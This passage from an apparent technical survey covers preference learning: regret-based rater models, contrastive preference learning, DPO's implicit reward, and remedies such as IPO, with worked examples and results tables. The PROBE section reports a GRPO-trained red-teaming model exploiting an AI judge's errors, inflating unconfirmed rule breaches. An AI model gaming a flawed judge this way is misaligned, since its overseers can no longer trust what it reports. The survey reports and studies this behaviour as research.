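Regret also doesn't depend on luck. In another of their examples, a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. Raters who consistently prefer the higher reward rank a win above the safe result and a loss below it in both cases, so their labels don't show whether the risk is worth taking. Labels from raters who judge by regret do, because these raters prefer the risky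 action when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses 10.

That solves the problem only for raters who care about averages. A safety-conscious rater might reject a gamble that loses 10 half the time, whatever its average. CPL would then interpret the label incorrectly, because its preference model doesn't account for aversion to outcome risk.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, using a delivery game on a grid. Regret predicted their choices better than total reward and led to better policies. The game involved no chance, so the study did not test how people judge gambles. The regret model assumes that raters can recognise good behaviour, which is less likely in tasks they know little about.

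### The advantage function and the CPL loss

Reinforcement learning already has a quantity that corresponds to regret. Let Q*(s, a) be the discounted total that a robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage is

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

A clip's regret is the discounted sum of its advantages with the sign reversed.

With the entropy bonus, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a) / alpha). The value V*(s) is alpha times the logarithm of the sum of these terms, so dividing by the sum gives π*(a|s) = exp(A*(s, a) / alpha). Taking logarithms,

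A*(s, a) = alpha × log π*(a|s).

If alpha is 1, an action the best policy takes half the time has an advantage of −0.69, and one it takes 1% of the time has an advantage of −4.6.

CPL replaces π* with the policy in training and puts these advantages into the Bradley-Terry model. If L(clip) is the sum of γ^t × log π(a|s) over the steps t of a clip, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(alpha × L(preferred clip) − alpha × L(other clip)).

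Suppose each clip has three steps, alpha is 1 and there is no discounting. If the policy gives each action in the preferred clip a probability of 0.5, and each action in the other clip 0.25, the clips' summed log probabilities differ by 3 × log 2 = 2.08. This implies that raters choose the preferred clip 89% of the time. Training needs no reward model, value function or simulator, but it does need the rater's discount factor, which Hejna and colleagues acknowledge would be hard to communicate in practice.

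DPO is the special case of contrastive preference learning in which each clip has one step and both clips start from the same state. With no next state, the advantage is r(s, a) − V*(s). V*(s) is the same for both actions, so it cancels and leaves the difference in reward that DPO uses. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty then changes log π to log(π/π_ref) and gives the DPO loss. The KL penalty also works for longer clips, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on that version to add safety constraints.

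### What CPL recovers

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the rater's optimal policy if it has unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model and if its policy is flexible enough to fit them. They also prove that, with any amount of data, CPL learns the optimal advantage function of some reward function.

The second guarantee holds for any policy, including an untrained one, because its proof takes alpha × log π(a|s) as the reward and shows that π is the best policy for it. The guarantee rules out an inconsistent set of advantages, which a separately trained network could produce, but doesn't show that the reward is close to the rater's.

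Even perfect training doesn't identify that reward. Cho and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal for every reward of the form

alpha × log π(a|s) + f(s) − γ × average of f(s′),

where f can be any function of the state. Setting f to the true value function gives the true reward, and setting it to zero gives the advantage. Regret is the same for all of them, so no number of regret-based comparisons can tell them apart. The last term depends on how the environment moves from one state to the next, so two rewards with the same best policy in one environment can have different best policies in another.

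Suppose, for example, that a robot in a circular corridor loses 1 point per step until it reaches a charger, which is 3 steps away to the left and 7 to the right. For simplicity, ignore discounting and the entropy bonus. Each step of the left route has an advantage of 0. On the right route, the first two steps each have an advantage of −2 and the rest have 0. Someone then blocks the passage on the left. A planner that uses the true reward sends the robot right, because pushing against the barrier loses a point every step. A planner that uses the old advantages as its reward keeps the robot pushing against the barrier forever, because pushing scores 0 and going right scores −4 in total.

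An ordinary reward model can fail in the same way. If raters judge by regret but a developer assumes they judge by total reward, the fitted model estimates the advantage instead of the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the consequences of this mistake. Hejna and colleagues prove that the exact optimal advantage, used as a reward, leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward in the same environment, so developers may not notice the mistake until conditions change. Knox and colleagues instead fit a reward under the regret model, but they guarantee only that it leads to the right optimal policies in the environment where raters made the comparisons.

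### Many policies fit equally well

With a finite dataset, CPL doesn't identify a unique policy. Suppose a robot has three possible actions in a single state, and raters compare only a and b, choosing a seven times in ten. If alpha is 1, the best-fitting policy is 2.33 times as likely to pick a as b. A policy that picks a, b and c with probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0% fits the data perfectly, but so does one with probabilities of 7%, 3% and 90%, even though nobody has judged c.

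Hejna and colleagues show that this problem is general. They build a matrix X with one row for each comparison and one column for each state-action pair. An entry is γ^t if the preferred clip contains that pair at step t, −γ^t if the other clip does, and 0 if neither does. The loss depends on the policy only through the product of X and the policy's log-probabilities. If X times a change in the log-probabilities is zero, that change leaves the loss the same. Such changes form the null space of X, which is usually large because there are far more state-action pairs than comparisons. The probabilities in each state must still add up to 1, but the probabilities of unseen actions can change to offset any change in the others.

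Hejna and colleagues choose among these policies by building a regulariser into the loss. They multiply the log-probabilities of the losing clip by a number λ between 0 and 1, which penalises policies that make both clips unlikely. Without the regulariser, both policies in the example have an average loss of 0.61. With λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.80 for the policy that never picks c and 1.56 for the one that usually picks it.

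In *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024) measured how preference training without a regulariser affects diffusion policies, which produce an action by removing noise from a random starting point in small steps. The table shows the relative change in success rate or score during preference training on three robot-arm tasks and three tasks with simulated walking or hopping bodies.

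| Task | No regulariser | Reference model, as in DPO | Term that keeps recorded behaviour likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | −42% | +22% | +40% |
| Drawer Open | −74% | +7% | +47% |
| Button Press | −100% | +61% | +59% |
| Walker | −95% | −89% | +75% |
| Hopper | −98% | −34% | +65% |
| Half-cheetah | −101% | −45% | +15% |

In the runs without a regulariser that Shan and colleagues examined closely, winning clips became more likely relative to losing ones, as the loss requires, but both became much less likely because the policy moved towards actions outside the data. A reference model helped only sometimes. It adds a fixed offset to the loss for each pair, which doesn't directly stop both probabilities from falling.

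The set of equally good policies represents epistemic uncertainty. In the three-action example, c's share could be anything from 0% to nearly 100%, and comparisons that included c would narrow this range. The Fisher information is zero for changes in the null space, so the standard error there is infinite. The regulariser selects one policy and discards the rest. Avoiding unseen actions is sensible pessimism, but the finished policy gives c a probability near zero whether raters rejected it a thousand times or never saw it. An operator would need to tell these cases apart to know when the robot should stop and ask for help.

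The same comparisons leave an explicit reward model equally uninformed about c, although developers could train several and see where their scores differ.

### The 2023 experiments

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. They trained policies to succeed about half the time, recorded 2,500 episodes for each task and cut out clips of 64 steps. The labels were based on estimates of each clip's regret from a separate model that always succeeded at the task, rather than on human judgments, so they were designed to fit CPL's assumption.

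The experiments used two kinds of dataset. The dense kind contained comparisons of every pair among 2,500 clips, about 3.1 million in total. The sparse kind had 20,000 clips but only 10,000 comparisons. The main baseline, P-IQL, trains a reward model on the comparisons and then uses an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which needs no new data from the robot.

With sparse comparisons, CPL beat P-IQL on five of the six tasks, and its advantage generally grew with dense comparisons. When the policies worked from camera images, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks with sparse data. In that setting, CPL had 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, while P-IQL had 9.6 million and trained in 16.5 hours. P-IQL's extra parameters include those of its reward model and value functions.

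Cho and colleagues later repeated the test with the same recorded behaviour but their own regret labels, which they warn may be noisier. The table compares their success rates for sparse comparisons with the rates Shan and colleagues list for the original data.

| Task | P-IQL, original data | CPL, original data | P-IQL, new labels | CPL, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 75.0% | 83.2% | 72.4% | 26.5% |
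| Button Press | 19.5% | 29.8% | 74.5% | 63.7% |
| Door Open | 79.0% | 77.9% | 58.5% | 28.5% |
| Drawer Open | 76.2% | 79.1% | 51.4% | 50.1% |
| Plate Slide | 55.5% | 56.4% | 76.3% | 65.1% |
| Sweep Into | 73.4% | 81.2% | 79.0% | 72.9% |

With the new labels, P-IQL outperformed CPL on every task. CPL beat P-IQL in only one of the 24 combinations of task and dataset that Cho and colleagues tried. CPL's early lead therefore seems to have depended on details of the data and labels.

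Cho and colleagues trace part of the problem to CPL's definition of regret, which assumes that the robot acts optimally after each recorded action. Real datasets mix clips from good and bad policies. The same position may be promising for a skilled policy and poor for a clumsy one, so labels based on what each policy went on to achieve can conflict. CPL treats these conflicts as random, although knowing which policy produced each clip would explain them. Their method, policy-labelled preference learning (PPL), adds that information. It succeeded 83.8% of the time on bin picking with mixed data and sparse comparisons, against 48.0% for P-IQL and 18.0% for CPL. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts this approach to text, where the model's own words fully determine the next state.

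Hejna and colleagues also ran a smaller test with human labels on simulated walking and hopping robots. The "Medium-Expert" datasets had 100 labels and the "Medium-Replay" datasets had 500. The table shows normalised scores, including those of Preference Transformer, another method that trains a reward model first.

| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Medium-Expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
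| Hopper-Medium-Replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Walker-Medium-Expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker-Medium-Replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |

CPL did much better than the other methods on one dataset and much worse on another, Walker-Medium-Replay. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the Walker-Medium-Replay labels didn't follow the regret model, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance. If so, the error came from a wrong assumption about the rater, and error bars would not show it, just as they don't show DPO's misspecification.

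There were also too few human labels to train with CPL directly, so the team first trained a model to predict which of two clips the rater would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. This model scores whole clips, so it can't serve as a reward for single actions.

### Later tests on robots

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied direct preference training to much larger robot models. Many of these models generate actions through diffusion or a related technique called flow matching. Finding the exact probability of an action then takes too much computation, so developers instead measure how accurately the model removes noise from the action. The implicit reward is therefore an approximation, which makes it harder to inspect.

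*CrossVLA* (Liu, 2026) applied preference training to two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The training used about 200 preference pairs per group of tasks, made without human raters from the models' own simulated attempts with added noise. DPO raised OpenVLA's average success rate from 62.75% to 73.2%, but that starting point was low compared with the 76.5% average that OpenVLA's developers had reported on the same tasks. For the second model, π0.5, Liu reports a gain of 1.15 percentage points over the published baseline, to 98.0%. But π0.5 also averaged 98.0% in Liu's own test without preference training, so this result is not evidence of an improvement.

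*Kairos* (2026) describes a robot model that uses a DPO-style loss to learn from failures, recoveries and near-unsafe events. Its developers curate the reward through the labels, as in the car-racing study, by ranking outcomes on criteria such as task completion, stable contact and safety margin.

The most extensive physical test involved folding clothes. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, taught robot arms three ways to fold each of three garments. For each style they used 60 demonstrations of the wanted fold as winners and 60 of a different fold as losers. They compared four preference methods with a plain diffusion policy trained only on the winners:

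- DPO contrasts one winner with one loser.
- Relative preference optimisation (RPO) contrasts each winner with every loser in a batch and gives more weight to losers recorded in similar-looking situations.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a good or bad label for each demonstration, not pairs.
- RKO, their own method, combines KTO's labels with RPO's weighting.

A score of 1 means that the robot completed every step of the fold. The table averages the scores for the three styles.

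| Method | Trousers | Sleeves | T-shirt | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion policy | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| RPO | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

DPO was not the best method on any of the nine tasks and did worse than the plain policy on four. RKO and KTO did clearly better on average, though each method had only ten runs per task and scores varied widely between runs. The preference methods also used the losing demonstrations and a reference model trained on the third folding style, so part of their advantage may come from this extra data.

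Most failures began when the arms or the cloth reached a position unlike any in the training data, and they were more pronounced for DPO and the plain policy. The robots stopped only when they finished the task, hit something or could not recover. None of the five methods estimates uncertainty about the preferred behaviour. Such an estimate might have allowed the robots to stop earlier.

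## Inspecting and correcting the reward: tests of the implicit reward

Users with safety-critical applications may want to curate a reward as well as know how uncertain it is. The usefulness of DPO's implicit reward for curation depends on how well it ranks responses and how easily developers can change it.

### What developers can do with an implicit reward

| Task | With a separate reward model | With DPO's implicit reward |
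|---|---|---|
| Score a new response | Run the reward model | Run the policy and the reference model |
| Audit for bias | Before or after training the policy | Only once the policy has learned the bias |
| Correct an error | Change the reward, then train the policy on it | Change the data, the loss or the reference model, then train the policy again |
| Change the size of a reward | Rescale the score | Add ratings or soft labels, because a plain choice records no size |
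| Combine objectives | Add the scores | Mix trained policies, or add another score to the loss |

The implicit reward is easy to compute when both the policy and the reference model are available. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models under realistic changes to their inputs, also covers DPO models whose reference model is missing. For these it sets the reference probability of every response to 1, so the score depends only on the policy's probability. This can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example with two prompts, the reference model gave one of the good responses only 10% of the time. Ideal training raises this to 45% and leaves the bad response at 55%. The implicit reward is correctly higher for the good response, by 2, but the policy's probability is higher for the bad one.

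Developers can audit the implicit reward only after training a policy, but they are then examining the policy that people will use. A separate reward model can pass its tests and still lead to a bad policy if reinforcement learning finds bad responses that score highly and that the tests did not include.

DPO also cannot learn from a score for a single response because, as *GIFT* (2025) explains, the term Z(x) cancels only between two responses to the same prompt. If a doctor marks one chatbot answer as dangerous and offers no alternative, someone would have to supply a second answer before DPO could use the correction. KTO, one of the methods in the clothes-folding study, avoids this problem by accepting good-or-bad labels for single responses.

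### How accurately it ranks responses

A basic test of any reward is whether it scores the preferred response higher in comparisons that developers held back from training. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference data, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new comparisons from the training dataset, the two kinds performed about equally, with the explicit model doing better in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model did better in more than 90%. Across five settings in which the test data differed from the training data, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

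Two of these settings each changed one thing, and the implicit reward did worse in both. In one, the team trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts stayed the same but the responses came from a different language model. Changes in the responses matter most for training, because a policy's own responses change as it learns.

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, shows a larger gap between implicit and explicit rewards. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO ranked the right response higher in 55.4% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Four explicit reward models scored between 61.9% and 70.0%. On safety questions, the DPO model scored 55.0% and the explicit models between 63.2% and 73.2%. But these models had different training data, so the type of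 reward may explain only part of the gap.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy either. In experiments on Anthropic's dialogue data in *Ultra-DPO* (2026), the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward on new pairs kept rising as the policy moved further from the reference model, but the policy's win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. In the RLHF run, the learned reward and the win rate rose together. Before its decline, DPO had a higher win rate than RLHF at comparable KL divergence.

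### Why rewording misleads the implicit reward

The gap in accuracy between explicit and implicit reward models is surprising because both can start from the same language model and use the same data and loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the gap to how each computes its score.

An explicit model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the whole response, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. Suppose that training changes only the final scoring layer. After one step on a pair, the score of a new response changes by

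c × h(new) · (h(winner) − h(loser)),

where h is the representation, the dot stands for the inner product (a measure of how well two lists of numbers align) and c is a positive number. A response whose representation resembles the winner's more than the loser's gains reward, even if it shares no words with the winner.

The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose that every response is one word long and that raters prefer "yes" to "no". Training raises the policy's internal score for "yes" and lowers the one for "no", but doesn't change the scores for "sure" and "nope". Their probabilities may still shift to keep the total at 1, but both change by the same factor, so their implicit rewards stay equal throughout training. An explicit reward model would probably score "sure" above "nope", because the representation of "sure" is closer to that of "yes". Razin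 and colleagues prove more generally that, for one-token responses and fixed representations, the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen responses stays at 50%.

The implicit reward's accuracy can fall below 50% with longer responses. When two different tokens would fit in the same place, making one more likely often makes the other less likely, so training on a preferred answer can lower the reward of a paraphrase. To test this, researchers took prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement and wrote four responses that agreed, which they labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked 100% of pairs correctly, but the implicit ones ranked about 2% correctly.

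Raising the implicit reward of a correct answer also makes the policy more likely to produce it. Other researchers had suggested that this gives an implicit reward a harder task, but Razin and colleagues prove that it need not make ranking harder. A policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ / beta). For a margin of 5 and a beta of 1, that factor is about 148, so if the reference model finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy may find one only about once in seven billion.

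They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding such a route is widely believed to be much harder than checking one. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, yet the policy never produced a valid cycle. Further experiments ruled out two other differences as the cause of the gap between implicit and explicit models, which remained when explicit models used the representation at every token, as implicit ones do, and when implicit models had no reference model.

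The team then trained both kinds of reward on real preference data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
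| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward was clearly better in one comparison, where models learned from chat and then ranked answers in mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't know why. Paraphrasing and translation lowered the explicit models' scores by almost 9 points, and explicit models trained on mathematics did no better than guessing on chat and code. The result for new chat pairs also differs from what Lin and colleagues found on familiar data, where there was no gap between implicit and explicit rewards.

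Auditors often reword a response to check that its score depends on its meaning. With an implicit reward, this test would reveal a real fault in the policy, because a drop in reward means that training has made the new wording less likely.

### Why two-stage training often wins

Even a more accurate reward model has no information beyond its training data. If developers fit a reward model to 10,000 human comparisons and use it to label a million new pairs, the new labels add no information about people's preferences. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that it makes the success of RLHF puzzling, because fitting a reward model can only lose information. They also confirm that RLHF and training directly on preferences reach the same policy under ideal conditions.

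Their experiments gave a different result. The task was to summarise Reddit posts. Both arms used DPO's loss, so the training algorithm could not explain any difference. One arm trained the policy directly on the human comparisons. The other fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and trained the policy on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring summaries. With GPT-4o as the judge, this second procedure, a form of the online DPO that Mistral also uses, consistently won more often. It also improved policies already trained with ordinary DPO, without any new human labels.

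Swamy and colleagues examined five explanations and found evidence against each as a full account, although they could not rule out that some contribute.

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The policy's own samples are more informative | Their labels come from a reward model fitted to the original comparisons |
| Ordinary DPO controls drift from the reference model less well | Both arms used the same control, and the gap remained |
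| Extra pairs make the training problem easier to solve | Nearly tripling the training set barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online DPO still improved the DPO policy when all the original responses came from one model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses | They do, but they are also more accurate on familiar ones, which this leaves unexplained |

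They favour an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, meaning that checking an answer is simpler than producing one. For example, a person can judge a summary without being able to write a good one. If the true reward is simple, a reward model can learn it from fewer comparisons, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are best for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies. DPO also has to learn the value of each next word, which depends on every way the summary could continue.

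"Simple" here describes the function a reward model learns, not the model's size, since reward models are usually as large as policies. Swamy and colleagues rely on evidence that large neural networks tend to learn simple functions when these fit the data. In their tests, a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them.

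If their explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as writing. In one test, the model wrote two-word summaries, and online DPO improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point, compared with a gap of 10 to 12 points in an experiment with full summaries. In another, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one, and online DPO brought no improvement.

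These tests don't fully separate the generation-verification gap from the problem with wording. ROUGE-L rewards particular words, so sensitivity to wording is less of a handicap in that test. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment shows that an implicit reward can be accurate on a task where generation is much harder than checking. Razin and colleagues accept that such a gap may explain why RLHF produces better policies, but not why explicit reward models rank responses more accurately.

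*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares RLHF and DPO theoretically, using simple reward models and policies built from fixed features, and finds that each has an advantage under different conditions. With n comparisons, RLHF's error from limited data shrinks in proportion to √(number of reward parameters / n), and DPO's, with a suitable beta, in proportion to √(number of policy parameters / n). For a million comparisons, 100 reward parameters and 10,000 policy parameters, these expressions equal 0.01 and 0.1. But if the reward model cannot represent the true reward, RLHF keeps an error that more data will not remove, while adjusting beta can reduce the corresponding error in DPO.

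### Changing the size of a reward

Developers may want to change the size of a reward without changing which response is better, for example by giving less credit for repeating a success. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) show why such a change may have little effect on DPO. They trained a language model to act as a customer of an AI flight-booking assistant and expose the assistant's breaches of 20 company rules. At each step the model proposed four messages, and a scoring system rated the conversations that followed.

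The team compared three training methods. DPO used only the best and worst of the four messages, as a winner and a loser. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, used how far each message's score was from the group's average. GFlowNet training teaches a model to produce conversations in proportion to their reward.

Suppose the four messages score 1, 2, 3 and 10, and a developer caps scores at 5. The cap doesn't change the winner or loser, so DPO's training step stays the same. Under GRPO, the cap lowers the group's average from 4 to 2.75. The message that scored 3 is now above average instead of below it, so training makes it more likely rather than less likely.

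When Mishra and colleagues recalibrated their reward, breaches found during training rose by 63% with GRPO and by 78% with GFlowNet training. DPO changed less, because the winner and loser often stayed the same after recalibration. The pattern was less clear in new conversations, where breaches per 100 conversations fell from 1,098 to 836 for DPO and rose from 1,090 to 1,176 for GRPO. The final version also made other changes, such as using more realistic scenarios, so these figures don't isolate the effect of reward size.

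Insensitivity to reward size can also be useful when the reward is wrong. An AI judge that scored compliance with four of the rules during training agreed with human reviewers only 39.6% of the time in a later check. GRPO exploited the judge's mistakes. During GRPO training, supposed breaches of a rule about asking for confirmation rose from 133 to 302, and a reliable program confirmed none of them. DPO showed no such increase.

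### Adding ratings to DPO

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, give DPO the sizes that plain choices lack. Their methods use the rating gap, which is the winner's rating minus the loser's. Their ratings DPO (RDPO) treats the ratings as a second reward and uses the loss

−log σ(implicit reward gap − (beta / beta₁) × rating gap).

The developer chooses beta₁, and a smaller value means more trust in the ratings. A second method, ML-RDPO, treats ratings as noisy measurements of the same reward. It adds to the DPO loss the term

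(rating gap − implicit reward gap)² / (2V),

where V is the variance of the noise in the ratings.

In the example of seven wins in ten, suppose that a's rating is 0.5 higher than b's, and that beta, beta₁ and V are all 1. RDPO adds 0.5 to the fitted gap of 0.85, so the policy picks a over b 79% of the time instead of 70%. ML-RDPO gives a gap of 0.56, between the 0.5 from the ratings and the 0.85 from the preferences, so the policy picks a over b 64% of the time. V acts as the uncertainty in the ratings, but Viano and colleagues tune it for performance instead of measuring it.

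Ratings are most informative when one response is much better than another. With a reward gap of 10, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons, so gaps of 10 and 12 look nearly the same in ordinary datasets. The known guarantees for DPO therefore weaken exponentially as the range of rewards grows. Viano and colleagues prove that ML-RDPO avoids this exponential dependence when the ratings are accurate.

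The experiments covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two sets of prompts. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six combinations and came second or third in the others. ML-RDPO beat DPO even when half of the training pairs had no rating. To test the effect of bad ratings, the researchers swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs. RDPO's performance fell quickly when beta₁ was 1/40, which gives the ratings more weight, but hardly changed when it was 1/10. Developers therefore have to judge how reliable the ratings are before training, because trusting faulty ones too much can make the policy worse.

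Both methods use only the difference between two ratings, so they cannot distinguish a pair of excellent responses from a pair of poor ones, even when the individual ratings would show which pair is which.

### Curating the reward through its data

Developers can influence the implicit reward by changing the comparisons the policy learns from, without modifying the policy directly. The sycophancy results for Olmo 3 showed how much the choice of pairs can matter. In *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, Liu and Yan (2026) detect one kind of problem before training by looking for conflict pairs, in which the preferred response does worse on a separate measure such as length or correctness. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the preferred response was the longer one in 57% of pairs. They also built pairs from school mathematics problems (GSM8K) with a preference for detailed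 explanations, and the preferred answer was wrong in 71% of them.

Their diagnostic is the ratio of two totals. Suppose the preferred response is 10 words longer in 60 pairs and 9 words shorter in 40. The differences total 360 words towards brevity and 600 towards length, so the ratio is 0.6. A ratio below 1 predicts that DPO will make responses longer. The diagnostic correctly predicted whether the unwanted measure would get worse on all six datasets they tried. Developers can calculate it before training because it requires only the scores of the training responses.

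The table shows the drawbacks of the obvious remedy, deleting the conflict pairs. Its figures come from the probabilities the policy gives to the two recorded responses in each pair, not from new responses.

| | Average length, HelpSteer2 | Preferred response, HelpSteer2 | Wrong answer, GSM8K | Preferred response, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,227 characters | 45.4% | 36.3% | 35.1% |
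| DPO without conflict pairs | 1,182 characters | 48.9% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| DPO on all pairs | 1,247 characters | 56.6% | 42.2% | 45.3% |

Deleting the conflict pairs made wrong answers much less likely but removed most of what DPO had learned about the stated preference. Liu and Yan's method, CoDPO, instead gives these pairs less weight, by an amount it calculates from the diagnostic. In their main comparison, the probability of a wrong answer on GSM8K still rose by 8.2 percentage points with CoDPO, compared with 12.9 points with DPO. Deleting the pairs would be better for users who care mainly about correct answers.

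CoDPO also changes the reward itself. If c is the cost of a response, such as its length, developers can replace the reference model's probabilities with values proportional to

reference probability × exp(−λ × c).

Ordinary DPO then targets the original reward minus beta × λ × c, so developers can subtract a known fault from the reward before training. RDPO makes the same adjustment with a rating in place of the negative cost. Both methods need a score for every training response from a separate source, which can be a person, a program or another model. Mistral's online version of DPO also needs a separate source of scores.

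### Selecting data and combining objectives

The implicit reward can score new responses for further training. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO, then had it generate new responses and used a reward to choose winners and losers for two more rounds of DPO. They compared the implicit reward with a separate reward model trained on the same original data. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4.

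| Source of the new labels | After DPO | After one more round | After two more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Separate reward model | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |

The implicit reward helped, but the improvement from the separate model was almost four times as large. Swamy and colleagues report a similar result without further training. They sampled several summaries from a DPO policy and kept the one with the highest implicit reward. This raised the win rate, but a separate reward model ranked the summaries significantly better.

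Developers can also combine objectives after direct training. Suppose two policies share a reference model and a beta, and each is the best policy for its own reward. The best policy for the average of the two rewards gives each response a probability proportional to the square root of the product of its probabilities under the two policies. If one policy picks a over b 90% of the time and the other picks each 50% of the time, the combined policy picks a 75% of the time. Calculating exact probabilities for whole responses again requires a sum over every possible text.

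Rewarded Soups avoids that sum by averaging the parameters of separately trained models, so developers can change the mix without retraining. MODPO instead combines the rewards during training. Liu and Yan used both as baselines and found that changing the weights traded the stated preference against the separate measure. On HelpSteer2, the Rewarded Soups mix that changed length the least added 3 characters, compared with 59 for DPO. It gave the preferred response a probability of 50.9%, below DPO's 56.6% but above the 45.4% before training. Developers can use such a mix to adjust the overall balance between objectives, but not to correct the reward of a particular response.

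## Over-optimisation and lost refusals in direct training

DPO builds its best estimate of the reward into the policy, including any errors in that estimate. Two experiments from 2024 show what can result. In one, policies improved and then got worse as training moved them away from the reference model. In the other, language models trained to refuse dangerous requests began to comply with more of them. The loss causes part of the problem, as an example with a single label can show.

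### Infinite reward gaps

Preference datasets usually contain one label for each pair of responses, so no finite reward gap fits best, as in the earlier example of three wins out of three. DPO's loss for the pair is 0.31 at an implicit reward gap of 1, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and it would reach zero only at an infinite gap.

The KL penalty is supposed to rule out such an extreme policy, but it has no effect here. The best policy depends on the reward gap divided by beta, so a larger beta weakens the effect of a finite gap, but an infinite gap stays infinite and the loser's probability is zero whatever beta is. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that small samples often produce this situation by chance. If 80% of people prefer a to b, three raters will all choose a about half the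 time, and DPO's best fit then never picks b. With only one rater, there is a one in five chance that the rater chooses b, in which case DPO's best fit never picks a, even though most people prefer it.

An explicit reward model is trained with the same loss as DPO and, in theory, learns the same infinite gap in reward between the winning and losing responses. In practice, developers regularise reward models, which keeps the rewards finite and lets the KL penalty hold the policy near the reference model. With a reward gap of 3 and equal reference probabilities, the policy picks the winner 95% of the time when beta, the strength of the penalty, is 1, and 73% of the time when beta is 3. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting of the reward model makes RLHF more robust, and that DPO loses the protection by skipping the reward model. Developers can still stop DPO early, but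 then how far the policy moves depends on the length of training as well as on beta.

### IPO's finite target

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose as a remedy, changes what the policy maximises. They show that under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO maximise the average log-odds that people prefer the policy's response to an alternative, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to them, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. IPO maximises the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. For a recorded pair, this leads to the loss

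(log(π(winner) / π(loser)) − log(π_ref(winner) / π_ref(loser)) − 1 / (2 × beta))².

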